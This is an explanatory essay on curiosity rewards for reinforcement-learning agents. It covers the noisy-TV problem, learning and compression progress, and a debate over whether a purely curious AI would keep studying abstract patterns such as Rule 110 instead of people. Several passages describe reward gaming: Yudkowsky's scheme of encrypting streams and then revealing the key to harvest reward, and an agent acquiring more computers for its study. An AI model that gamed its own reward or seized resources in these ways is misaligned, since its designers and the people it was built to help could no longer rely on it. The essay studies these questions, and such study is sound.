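# Endless learnable patterns and curiosity rewarded by learning progress

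## Curiosity as a reward for learning, and the question it raises

In machine learning, curiosity usually means a reward that a program computes from its own learning. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) acts, observes what follows, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward normally comes from outside, as points in a game or a penalty for hitting a wall, and it can be rare. An agent that scores only on reaching the far end of a maze may never get there by wandering, and then it has nothing to learn from. So researchers add a second, intrinsic reward for finding things out, and in some experiments they switch off the outside reward altogether. An agent with no other reward goes wherever its curiosity reward is highest, so its behaviour depends heavily on how its designers define that reward.

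### Prediction error and the noisy TV

The oldest definition rewards the agent for errors in predicting its next observation. The larger the difference between the prediction and the actual observation, the larger the reward. The agent therefore earns little in familiar places, which keeps it moving to unfamiliar ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents of this kind in 1990 and has worked on artificial curiosity ever since. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and trained the agents without the game score. The better of their two main versions still collected more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They suspect this is partly because game designers tend to put new sights in the direction of success.

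Rewarding an agent for surprise causes trouble when events are random. If we measure surprise in bits, an event to which the agent's model gave probability one half earns one bit. A fair coin then earns the agent one bit on every toss, even after the agent has learned a perfect model of the coin. Burda and colleagues make the general point that with a perfect model, the expected reward still equals the entropy of the next observation (its average unpredictability), so the agent seeks out whatever is most random.

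The standard example is a television showing static, which gives the "noisy-TV problem" its name. Burda and colleagues built a version by putting a TV in a maze of nine rooms and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. Counting only errors about things the agent can influence rules out static on a distant screen. But as Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) recount in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, this fix fails once the agent holds the remote control, because the agent can then influence the screen.

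### Learning progress and compression progress

Schmidhuber's own fix, in 1991, was to reward improvement instead of error. Learning progress is the rate at which a learner's predictions or skills improve on some data or task. In the simplest version, the agent makes a prediction, sees the outcome, trains on it once and predicts again, and the reward is the drop in error between the two predictions. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes a toy world where every red box contains a new, easily learned geometric pattern and every blue box contains white noise. The agent learns nothing from a blue box, so it gets no reward. It also gets no reward for reopening a red box, because it already knows the pattern. The best policy is to open the next unopened red box.

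Compression progress is the same idea in bits. A learner that has found a regularity in its past observations can store them in less space, and the saving measures how much it has learned. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, defines the reward at step t+1 as

C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Here h(≤t+1) is the agent's entire stored history up to and including step t+1. The compressor, a program that encodes this history, is p(t) before the latest round of learning and p(t+1) after it. C(p, h) is the number of bits it takes to store the history h with the compressor p, counting both the program and any corrections it needs. The difference is the number of bits saved. Take a history of 1,000 binary digits, and suppose that the rule "write 01 over and over, 1,000 digits in all" costs 40 bits to write down:

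| History | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101…, pattern not yet found | 1,000 | 40 | 960 |
| 0101…, pattern already found | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 500 digits of 0101…, then 500 coin tosses | 1,000 | 540 | 460 |

Both terms of the formula must use the same history. If the first term used the history up to step t and the second the history up to t+1, every fresh coin toss would add a bit and count as a loss, and the agent would do best to observe as little as possible. With a fixed history, only a change in the compressor can produce a reward. An agent in a dark room soon has nothing left to compress, and an agent in front of static never finds anything to compress, so neither gets a reward. Schmidhuber calls both situations boring in *Driven by Compression Progress*.

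Learning progress and compression progress are closely related, but they can differ. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) point out in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that learning progress works with any measure of performance and ignores the size of the model, whereas compression progress takes that size into account.

### Does it work in practice?

Both rewards solve the noisy-TV problem in principle, but the agent has to estimate its own progress, and a crude estimate can be worse than none. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, compared several curiosity rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well the agent's model predicted the learnable half.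 The agent rewarded for raw error had an average error of 7.11, about the same as guessing grey for every pixel, so it had learned practically nothing. The simple before-and-after version of learning progress reduced the error to 2.94, but an agent walking at random reached 2.35. The before-and-after difference relies on a single sample, which is unreliable in a noisy place. Bhaskara and Wang's own reward, which subtracts a learned estimate of the error that training cannot remove, reached 1.86.

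Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address the same weakness with a method called Learning Progress Monitoring. Their agent trains two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second predicts how large an error the previous version of the first would have made in the present situation. The reward is this predicted error minus the first network's actual current error, so chance variation in noise is less likely to be mistaken for progress.

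Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to the same picture again, and a picture of a 1 led to a random digit between 2 and 9. Learning Progress Monitoring's reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues needed about 400, and until then it rewarded the two differently, so an agent would have favoured the random one for a while. The second test used a three-room maze with 2,176 positions, in three versions: one without noise, one with a wall of flickering pixels, and one where standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Averaged over the three, with ten runs of each, Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,347.6 positions, 7.6% more than the next best method, though another method did slightly better in the maze without noise. The third test used a car in a valley. Adding noise reduced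 the share of possible states that the agent visited by 12.4%, compared with 33% to 86% for six other methods, but four of those six visited more states when there was no noise. Rewarding learning progress seems to make agents more robust to noise, but it is not obviously the best way to explore a world without noise. How to estimate learning progress is also still an open question. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes estimating it from changes in the network's parameters instead of from the network's errors.

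Hou and colleagues also found that in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very hard to earn, the curiosity reward faded as the agent ran out of new things within reach. At around 20 million steps, the agent reached a new part of the game and the reward rose sharply again. The reward should work this way, and it does no harm in a game because a game has a limited number of rooms.

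### Structure that does not run out

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a curiosity reward that would lead an agent to ignore a TV flipping at random between a few preset images, but notes that a TV showing an infinite series of new images could still keep the agent watching forever. An agent rewarded for learning progress would ignore the second TV too if it learned nothing from the images. But if each image contained a new regularity that the agent could learn, the agent would never run out of things to learn from the TV, and so could keep earning reward by watching it.

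Cellular automata are the simplest candidates for such a supply. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update in steps by one fixed local rule. The famous example, Conway's Game of Life, uses a two-dimensional grid. Rule 110 is simpler because it uses a single row of cells, each 0 or 1, and a cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
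|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110. Take the row 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 0, with zeros beyond both ends. The first two cells are each at the center of 000 and stay 0. The third is at the center of 001 and becomes 1. The fourth (010), fifth (101), sixth (011) and seventh (110) are all 1 in the new row. The last is at the center of 100 and stays 0. The new row is 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0, and a second update gives 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0. On a long row, shapes form, drift and collide, and with a suitable repeating background Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, uses it as his example of something that might occupy a purely curious machine.

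A pattern like this contains hardly anything to learn by one standard measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A very short program, consisting of the table above, the first row and the instruction to repeat, can output a million rows of Rule 110 grown from a simple start. Kolmogorov complexity also limits compression progress, since no compressor can get below the shortest program. A learner with unlimited time would find that program, collect its reward once, and get no further reward from the pattern.

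Real learners have limited time, memory and computation, and no general method finds the shortest program for given data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore use a time-bounded version, the length of the shortest program that produces the string within r steps. This length can fall as r grows, and each fall reflects a regularity that can be exploited only with the extra steps. Epiplexity, a recent measure, is meant to quantify the structure that a bounded learner can extract. Learnable structure is therefore regularity that a given learner has not yet found but could find with the time and computation it has, so it differs between learners. For example, a pseudorandom stream looks like noise to a limited compressor until the compressor obtains the short seed that generated it. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) takes this example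 from an earlier criticism of compression progress. Reward also depends on how compression is scored. Schmidhuber offers a variant of C in which halving the running time counts as much as saving one bit. Under that variant, an agent that already knows the table for Rule 110 can keep earning reward by finding faster ways to compute distant rows.

### Three separate claims

A sink is a source of reward that can hold an agent's attention indefinitely at the expense of everything else. The noisy TV is a sink for an agent rewarded for prediction error. It is an open question whether endless learnable patterns are a sink for an agent rewarded for learning progress, so that it never studies human affairs, meaning people's behaviour, language, institutions and history. The question matters most for an agent without a social prior, which is a bias towards people, their faces, speech or records that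 designers build in or training instils before curiosity starts to guide the agent. A system that has first learned from a large amount of human text already has a large social prior.

The worry combines three claims that need separate arguments. One is that the supply of learnable patterns is endless. This depends on the learner as well as the patterns, since a regularity the learner can't learn is only noise to it. Endless reward also doesn't prove an endless supply, because reward can continue after there is nothing left to learn about the world. Viteri and colleagues construct a world of two buttons in which the first press determines every later observation. In one specially chosen description language, the total compression progress is still infinite, because the history keeps getting longer and each time the compressor saves at least one more bit by updating its model to match. In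 a slightly different language, the reward stops after the first update. The endless reward in this example therefore comes from the choice of description language and is not evidence about automata.

The further claim that the agent would prefer the patterns to people does not follow from the patterns being endless. The agent compares how much it could learn from each source and the resources this would take, so it may prefer a finite source it can learn from quickly to an endless one it can learn from only slowly. The patterns also don't need to be endless for the agent to prefer them, because a finite supply that outlasts the machine would have the same effect.

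Facts about automata cannot establish that such a preference would be bad. The formula for compression progress contains no term for people, and *Driven by Compression Progress* openly assumes that better compression is good, setting aside the chance that curiosity might "kill the cat". A program that spends all its time studying Rule 110 on one spare computer harms nobody. It is a failure if its makers meant it to help people, and it may be dangerous if it can acquire more computers for its study.

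## The view that curiosity alone would stay with abstract patterns

Steven Byrnes objects that a program absorbed in Rule 110 might never become generally intelligent. He makes this argument in *Two Subsystems*, the third post in an online series about AI that learns roughly as a human brain does, which he last revised in January 2026. In 2010, Moshe Looks, then a researcher at Google, argued that compression progress would reward things no human cares about, and proposed a remedy similar to Byrnes's.

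### Curiosity without a direction

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, learns from scratch, meaning that its outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. The smaller part consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch, and sends the larger part its rewards. In Byrnes's simplified example, a human gets rewards for high social status and a squirrel for burying nuts, so similar learning algorithms produce very different animals. Anyone building a brain-like AI would have to write the equivalent of the smaller part, and Byrnes asks which rewards it must contain for the AI to become generally intelligent.

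Byrnes thinks an AI needs curiosity, at least early in training. An AI that already knows a lot and is trying to invent a better solar cell will look for new information because it has learned that information helps, but an AI that knows nothing yet has no such reason. Byrnes doubts that curiosity would be enough, though, because on its own it would be "completely undirected". The AI might "spend eternity running Rule 110 in its head, finding deeper and deeper patterns" and ignore the physical universe. Or it might study the shapes of clouds and ignore people and technology.

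One could stop an agent from simulating automata internally by rewarding only what it learns through its senses, but the agent could still study clouds through a camera and learn nothing about people.

Byrnes therefore suggests adding an innate drive to attend to people, language or technology, like the one newborns seem to have for faces and speech. In the terms used here, that is a social prior. A new learner has no concept of people, so the drive has to rely on a crude detector. Byrnes considers this easy to build. A program that recognizes human speech would do, even if it sometimes made mistakes.

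He writes that he doesn't know for sure whether the drive towards people is necessary. He puts a question mark beside it, and beside curiosity, in his list of requirements, and adds that the AI may need the drive only early in training. He offers no experiment or calculation. Whether an early drive would be enough also depends on what the designers do later. If they switch off curiosity once the AI is familiar with its environment, its other goals determine what it studies. If they switch off only the drive towards people, a purely curious AI could go back to its automata, unless what it has learned about people by then lets it make faster progress by studying them.

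The drive Byrnes proposes might get an AI to pay attention to people and learn about human affairs without making it care about them any more. He puts sympathy, guilt and the sense of fairness in a separate category of drives that general intelligence does not require, and points out that high-functioning sociopaths understand people well while lacking some of the usual social instincts.

### A random-looking sequence and its seed

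The two-page conference paper *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) criticizes compression progress specifically, using a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. Viteri and colleagues took their example of a pseudorandom stream from this earlier criticism. The thought experiment uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that turns a random string (the seed) into a longer string that looks random.

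Suppose the seed is n bits long and the output is 2n bits. The agent sees the output and could look up the seed, but hasn't yet. With limited computation it finds no regularity in the output, so it has to store all 2n bits. Once it looks up the seed, it can instead store the seed and the generator's short code, which takes about n bits. Its reward is the saving of about n bits, so a longer seed gives a larger reward, without limit. Most people would find this very uninteresting, as Looks remarks.

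The size of the reward depends on how the agent's measure of storage treats running time. If the measure ignores running time, the agent doesn't need the seed. It can store about the first n bits of the output and an instruction to try every possible seed until one reproduces those bits, then generate the rest from that seed. This takes about n bits, as much as storing the seed, so looking up the seed saves no storage.

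Schmidhuber's time-sensitive variant adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. Trying all 2ⁿ seeds takes about n·2ⁿ steps, and the logarithm of that is n + log n. Looks takes this figure as the whole cost before the agent knows the seed and n as the cost afterwards, and concludes that the reward shrinks to log n. But the calculation leaves out the n bits of output that the search program must store in order to recognise the right seed. With those included, the cost beforehand is about 2n + log n, no better than storing the output as it stands, and the reward is about n again. For a seed of 1,000 bits, ignoring the generator's own code, the figures are roughly these:

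| Treatment of running time | Bits before looking up the seed | Bits after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot run the search | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Running time is free | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Logarithmic cost, as Looks counts it | 1,010 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Logarithmic cost, with the stored output included | 2,010 | 1,010 | 1,000 |

A logarithmic penalty for running time does not remove the problem. The problem would disappear if running time were not counted at all, but every real agent has limited running time, and Looks points out that compression progress is meant for agents too limited to try every seed.

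Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised much the same objection from the audience when Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) covered the talk live. In *AI Alignment*, a 2016 talk published by the research institute MIRI, Yudkowsky recalls telling Schmidhuber that the best way to maximise such a reward is to build something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. With a 256-bit key and a stream that decrypts to a million ones, each round would earn the agent nearly a million bits, and it could then start again with a new key.

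In both puzzles the agent is given a key, but with Rule 110 it has to find any regularities itself. The puzzles still give reason to doubt that compression progress will pick out the things people find worth studying. The reward depends only on the number of bits saved, and a worthless discovery can save arbitrarily many bits.

### Weighting progress by what the data are about

Looks's answer is to weight compression progress by the kind of data being compressed. Bits saved on the contents of books or on pictures of human faces would count, but bits saved on a pseudorandom sequence would not. Looks gives no formula, but the simplest one would multiply the bits saved on each kind of data by a weight chosen in advance and add up the results. If automata had a weight of 0.01 and human speech a weight of 1, an automaton would have to yield a hundred times as many bits as speech to hold the agent's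 attention.

Looks concedes that the weighted principle is less elegant, though perhaps more practical. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the agent needs a way to tell the kinds of data apart. Weights also work differently from the drive that Byrnes proposes. Speech may be too hard for a new learner to make any progress on, in which case a progress reward would be zero whatever its weight. A reward for attending to speech would keep the learner listening until progress became possible, but might also keep it listening after it had nothing left to learn. A weighted progress reward would stop at that point.

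Looks believes that human curiosity is already weighted. His clearest evidence is our interest in faces and personal relations, but he extends the claim to music and mathematics, which he thinks are worth compressing only because they are rooted in bodily experience. *Driven by Compression Progress* gives a simpler account, in which the same unweighted drive motivates infants, comedians and pure mathematicians. Neither paper tests its account on mathematicians. If the simpler account is right, some people already spend much of their lives the way Byrnes fears a machine would, although hunger, company and a human upbringing regularly interrupt them.

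### The argument in four premises

Neither Byrnes nor Looks sets out the case for a sink step by step. To get from curiosity to an agent that stays with abstract patterns for ever, one needs four premises:

1. For the agent in question, abstract patterns offer an endless supply of learnable structure.
2. The supply is cheap to reach, because the agent can generate the patterns itself, even inside its own computation.
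3. Progress on the patterns is at least as fast as progress on anything else.
4. Nothing in the reward favours people.

If an agent makes progress equally fast on patterns and on people, it will choose the patterns because they are easier to reach. But the speeds have to be equal all the time. If they were equal only on average, the agent would leave its automata whenever something else offered faster progress, and it would learn something about the world while away.

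Byrnes and Looks accept that plain curiosity has no preference for people, and they want designers to add one. The OMNI framework also modifies plain curiosity, by using a language model to judge which tasks people would find worth learning.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber do not refute this view. They accept that an agent might recognise familiar motifs in new data, such as linguistic structures or physics-like patterns, and expect progress there. They regard this as choosing a prior, an expectation about which data will be compressible. Such a prior might send an agent to human speech first, but if speech yielded less progress than expected, the agent would revise its expectation and turn to other data. An agent with Looks's weights would still value a bit saved on speech more than a bit saved on an automaton.

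Under two standard priors, they prove that the chance of a further breakthrough on given data falls exponentially with the effort spent since the last one. All else being equal, an agent should therefore work on whatever has rewarded it most recently. An agent that followed this advice would abandon Rule 110 after a long period without a breakthrough.

Some patterns may never go through a period without learning progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that some sources reveal new regularities at one level of description after another, almost without end. Their examples include the Game of Life and the Mandelbrot set, a fractal that a very short formula generates, but also weather, climate and living things. For such sources they expect a long record of progress to predict more progress, but they have not found a formal prior that captures this. They therefore come close to agreeing with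 Byrnes about the supply of patterns. But if the natural world also supplies new patterns almost without end, automata have no advantage in that respect, and the outcome depends on how fast the learner makes progress and how much effort that takes.

*Driven by Compression Progress* describes an agent that gets bored with data once it could learn to compress other data with less effort. Anyone who expects a purely curious machine to prefer people has to argue that, at least some of the time, it can learn to compress data about people with less effort than abstract patterns. Someone who thinks that a limited learner soon finds all the regularities within its reach would instead deny that the supply of learnable abstract patterns is endless.

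### Does a pattern in the head count as experience?

The premise about easy access depends on what the agent's history contains, since the agent can save bits only on data in its history. The appendix to *Driven by Compression Progress* defines the history as a list of triples, each consisting of an input from the environment, an action and a reward. Rows of Rule 110 that the agent computes internally are not part of this history, so a better description of them saves no bits. Under this definition, the agent would get no curiosity reward for computing them unless what it found also helped to compress something it had observed.

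The same paper describes an earlier design, from 1997, in which computations inside the machine do count. It has two competing modules made of programs in a general-purpose language. One module proposes a computation and bets on the outcome, and the other can accept the bet by predicting something different. The system then runs the computation and transfers curiosity reward from the loser to the winner. Schmidhuber treated the programs' working memory as part of the environment, so one module could win a bet that cell 500 of a Rule 110 row will be 1 after 10,000 steps, even if neither module observed anything outside the machine. A module earns nothing from results its opponent can already predict, which encourages both to keep searching for deeper ones.

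In a reply to a comment on *Two Subsystems*, Byrnes says that signals from the learning part of the brain feed into the calculation of reward. So a curiosity reward in a brain-like AI could respond to thoughts as well as sights, depending on how its designers set it up.

Even if internal computation counts, an agent that generates its own patterns has less to learn from them. To compute Rule 110 row by row, it must already use the eight-entry table, which predicts each next row perfectly. Deeper regularities, such as what happens when two moving shapes collide, can't improve those predictions. They can help the agent compute distant rows with less work, but under Schmidhuber's time-sensitive measure even a millionfold speed-up counts for only about 20 bits. A discovery that shortened one day of sensory data by 1%, at 100,000 bits per second, would save more than 86 million bits.

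A compressor with a strict time limit could gain more, because a shortcut that lets it compute a distant row in time saves almost all the bits in that row. But an agent that computed the row itself had enough time to do so, so the limit matters only if the compressor has less time than the rest of the agent. Byrnes's example is therefore more convincing for an agent rewarded for getting better at tasks it sets itself, such as predicting row 10,000 from row 1 within a second, than for one rewarded for compressing its history. The first agent could keep improving long after it had learned the table.

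Keeping internal computation out of the history wouldn't keep automata out either. The agent could print the rows on a screen and look at them, and they would then enter the history as actions and inputs. They would also take up some of the agent's capacity to observe. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain could store 100,000 bits of input per second over a lifetime, and a row of 1,000 cells updated 100 times a second would use all of that. An agent with that capacity could not record the automaton in full and watch people at the same time. Each bit from the automaton would take up as much capacity as a bit from a conversation, though the automaton would always be available.

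## The view that a curious machine would study people, at least for a time

Schmidhuber expects curious machines to study people, even though his formula does not favour people. His fullest account comes near the end of *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a December 2018 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He predicts that within a few decades AIs will solve almost every important kind of problem better than people. He expects them to move into space, where most of the energy and raw material is, and work as curious scientists. At first, life and their own origins in human civilisation will fascinate them. Once they understand these they will lose interest, "like anybody who loses interest in things he understands", and other AIs will become their most interesting sources of information.

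Elon Musk made a stronger claim in 2023, soon after founding the AI company xAI. He thought a sufficiently curious machine would want humanity to continue because humanity is interesting, and he put no time limit on that interest.

### How Schmidhuber's forecast has changed

In 2017, Schmidhuber gave two different explanations of what would interest intelligent machines. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he said artificial curiosity would make them "super interested in us" until they understood life and civilisation, and that they would later be much more interested in each other. In a BCG interview, *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he did not mention this early interest in people. He said most beings, including politicians and frogs, are mainly interested in those similar to themselves, because they share goals and can therefore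 cooperate or compete. For the same reason, he expected superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in other superintelligent AIs.

A machine whose interest in people depends on learning stops studying them when it has learned what it can, while one whose interest depends on shared goals keeps watching them for as long as they can help or hinder it, however well it understands them. The frogs fit only the explanation based on shared goals. Evolution gave them an interest in other frogs, so they are a better example of the innate drive that Byrnes proposes than of curiosity.

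Teslarati's *AI machines will lose interest in humans once they surpass their intelligence*, an article from about 2018, quotes Schmidhuber as saying that he talked to Musk "for hours" and told him that smarter machines would at some point lose interest in humans.

The clearest change in Schmidhuber's view came in a November 2024 talk, *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, 2024). He still expects AI scientists to be "super interested" in how they emerged from civilisation, but he guesses that only specialists, the "AI historians", will want details such as who published what and when. In 2018 he expected the machines as a group to lose interest, whereas in 2024 he expects a few to go on studying human history while most do other things, much as a few people study ants.

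A later interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs* (2025), returns to the older version, at least according to the podcast's description, in which the AIs are fascinated by their origins but more interested in other AIs and in expanding through space. The hosts filmed it some time before releasing it in January 2025, so it doesn't show that Schmidhuber changed his mind again. His statement in Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026), which announced him as the Tokyo company's chief scientific advisor, is about machines that understand the physical universe and doesn't mention their interest in people.

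### A forecast about machines that are already intelligent

Schmidhuber's forecast doesn't answer Byrnes's worry about a program that knows nothing yet, because the machines it describes are already smarter than people when their fascination with people begins.

In the 2024 talk, Schmidhuber compares such machines to babies, who in his view learn mostly from experiments they invent and rather little from their parents. So he isn't assuming that the machines start with much social knowledge from human text. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he describes one method, called PowerPlay. The program searches all formally describable problems for the easiest one it can't yet solve, learns to solve it, and checks that it can still solve the old ones. Asked whether such a program might get stuck on trivial questions, he says no, because each new problem has to be beyond its present abilities.

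That rules out repetition, but it doesn't lead the program to study people. A question about how two shapes collide in Rule 110 is also beyond the program's abilities if answering it takes a new method. PowerPlay will choose questions of that kind as long as some are easier than the easiest unsolved question about people. If the supply of easier questions never ends, it may never study people.

Schmidhuber also doesn't say why a machine's origins should interest it more than other subjects. We can infer one reason from his account of self-awareness. The agent is the only thing present in all of its own experience, so a program that compresses this experience will form a representation of the agent. Learning who built it and why could then help the agent predict its own behaviour. But this would give it much more reason to study engineers and the history of computing than opera or marriage.

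### Why understanding would end the interest

The idea that interest fades with understanding follows from compression progress. In Schmidhuber's example, a network that sees many faces learns a prototype, and after that it only has to store how each new face differs from the prototype.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a face takes 10,000 bits to store on its own and 2,000 bits as a set of differences from the prototype, which itself takes 10,000 bits. An agent that has seen 100 faces needs 1,000,000 bits to store them before it finds the prototype and 210,000 bits afterwards, so its reward is 790,000 bits. The next face adds 2,000 bits to the history and brings no reward. Faces become rewarding again only if the agent finds a regularity in the differences, such as a family resemblance or the effects of age.

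A curious machine might also lose interest in human affairs. If it knew the general principles by which people trade, quarrel and form institutions, it could treat each new company or war as another example of a pattern it had already learned. It could get bored even if it couldn't predict every detail, since the remaining details might be noise to it.

Schmidhuber himself supplies some evidence against this. In discussing unemployment, he says that nobody two hundred years ago would have predicted that people would make money as YouTube bloggers, and he expects people to keep inventing new jobs that consist of dealing with each other in new ways. It is hard to see how a machine could finish understanding a civilisation that keeps changing. But how much the machine learns from the blogger depends on whether the job follows from principles that already explained actors and pamphleteers, or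 changes how people form opinions or friendships.

Understanding also rarely comes all at once. Schmidhuber describes the history of science as a history of compression progress. Kepler found that the planets move in ellipses, which made the records of their positions much shorter. Newton explained the planets and falling objects with the same law, and Einstein accounted for most of the small errors that remained. Studying the same planets led to progress three times, with more than two centuries between Newton and Einstein. A machine might likewise return to studying people after it seemed to have finished. But it might also stop too early, because an agent that gave up after a long period without a breakthrough, as Herrmann and Schmidhuber's result suggests it should, would have abandoned the planets long before Einstein.

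An agent with the capacity of one human brain would need about 250 years to take in a single second of the experience of eight billion people, so the machine would not run out of data. But it might stop finding regularities that it had not already found in other people.

### Other learners as a subject

Schmidhuber's forecast ends with the machines studying each other, apparently without losing interest. The best argument for this is that another learner changes in response to whoever studies it, whereas Rule 110 follows the same table however much an observer knows about it. A rival that notices its habits have become predictable can adopt new ones, and the observer then has to start again.

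Schmidhuber's 1990 agents already included a contest of this kind, between a network that acted and a network that predicted the consequences. As each network improved, it gave the other something new to learn.

A simple game shows the argument's strength and its limits. One player picks heads or tails and the other tries to predict the pick. Suppose the picker chooses heads three times out of four. Once the predictor has learned this, its average surprise is about 0.81 bits per pick. If the picker then switches to choosing tails three times out of four, the predictor's average surprise rises to about 1.60 bits, then falls back to 0.81 as the predictor learns the new habit. This drop is 0.79 bits of learning progress, and the predictor can make the same progress again after every switch.

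But the picker in this example has only two habits. If the predictor forgets one habit each time it learns the other, a reward that compares errors before and after training will continue indefinitely as it relearns them, even though it never discovers anything new. Compression progress is less vulnerable to this problem, because a compressor that has stored both habits only has to record when the picker switches. So other learners can provide endless reward without endless learnable structure, as the two buttons of Viteri and colleagues did.

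The picker can also play too well for the predictor to learn anything, because the best strategy in this game is to choose at random. A picker that changes its habits faster than the predictor can follow has the same effect. Another learner can be an inexhaustible subject only if it keeps developing new regularities at a pace the observer can follow. A game with two moves leaves little room for new regularities, but science, trade and language leave a great deal. Experiments with agents that watch other agents can show whether such subjects attract attention, but no finite experiment can show that they are inexhaustible.

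People are learners too, and would adapt to a machine that studied them, so the argument needs another reason why the machine would prefer other machines. Speed might be one, because a machine that had learned how human institutions work could wait years for them to change, while other AIs might change within hours. Size might also matter, since a large enough machine could hold a detailed model of a person but not of another machine as complex as itself. Schmidhuber also expects trillions of different AIs, competing in niches that keep appearing and disappearing. If there were only one machine, people would be the most capable learners it could find, unless it built new ones.

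### Musk's maximally curious AI

Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Musk's proposal for a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. Musk thought this AI would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and added that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He called this his best idea for making AI safe.

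Musk doesn't explain in these remarks what makes humanity interesting. Alexander suggests that people are harder to predict than moon rocks and can behave in more complex ways, and he would like to think that this makes them objectively more interesting. But even if he is right, Musk compares people only with their absence and with an empty planet. If an agent learned five units an hour from people, one from Mars and eight from automata, Musk's comparison would be correct, but the agent would still never study people.

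The agent could also study things that don't exist yet. Alexander asks whether people are more interesting than intelligent lizard-people, and suspects that after a thousand years of studying humans the machine would find the lizards more appealing. Automata and puzzles are more serious competitors for the agent's attention, because they take fewer resources to make than lizard-people.

Musk's claim seems more plausible if the machine can study many things at once. Suppose it learns less from each extra computer it uses to study automata. At some point it will learn more by using the next computer to study people, even though automata were the better use of the first. People would then keep a share of its attention without being the most interesting thing in the universe. If the amount it learns from each extra computer studying automata doesn't fall in this way, people may get no share.

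Like Schmidhuber, Alexander thinks the interest would fade. He says scientists have sometimes built colonies of very contented rats to see what would happen, and went back to other experiments once they knew. He adds that the machine might not need real people for long. It could learn the basic principles from a few thousand people and then simulate others, perhaps as crudely as the computer game SimCity, whose citizens have little more than preferences about traffic.

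A simulation that crude would soon bore an agent rewarded for learning progress, because it could only work out the consequences of what the agent already knew. But a simulation based on detailed brain scans might contain regularities that the agent had copied without understanding, so the agent could go on learning about people from it.

Even if a machine stayed interested in people, Musk's argument gives no reason to expect that it would find the same parts of human life interesting as they do. In another of Alexander's examples, the most complex thing about people turns out to be how their fingerprints form, while their food culture is a boring result of a few taste receptors.

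Alexander's example of a machine that prefers random noise to people, because noise is more complex, doesn't apply to learning progress. But he also guesses more generally that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something people find very boring will score extremely high. The seeds in Looks's paper and Yudkowsky's encryption keys are examples for compression progress.

His other main objection is that nobody knows how to build a maximally curious AI. If trainers reward an AI whenever it acts curious, they can't tell which of many possible kinds of curiosity it has acquired. It might be curious about existing things but not about things that don't exist yet, and so take no interest in what future children would do. This is less of a problem when a formula computes the reward, because the designers at least know what they are rewarding.

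Musk also wanted the AI to be "maximally truth-seeking". In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that happy, healthy and free people are not a particularly efficient use of resources for producing truths. Whether a truth-seeking machine would still pay attention to people depends on which truths count. If all truths count equally, it can produce as many as it likes by adding numbers, without needing people. A machine rewarded for learning progress would get no reward from sums once it had learned to add. It would need subjects it could still learn from, and people might be among them.

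xAI's chatbot, Grok, can't settle the question, because any lasting interest it showed in people could come from its training on human text instead of from curiosity.

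## The view that a sense of what matters must be taken from humans

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) deliberately use the social prior that a language model gets from human text. They expect an agent guided by learning progress alone to waste its time, so they use a language model, which they call a model of interestingness, to judge which tasks people would find worth learning.

Proponents of this view work in open-ended learning, which tries to build agents that keep acquiring new skills forever. Such an agent needs an endless supply of tasks, but most of those tasks may be worthless.

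### Learnable but pointless

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that could learn to lay out forks and knives in one arrangement, then in a slightly different one, and continue indefinitely without trying anything else. Filtering out tasks that are too hard or already mastered doesn't help, because each new arrangement is learnable and not yet learned.

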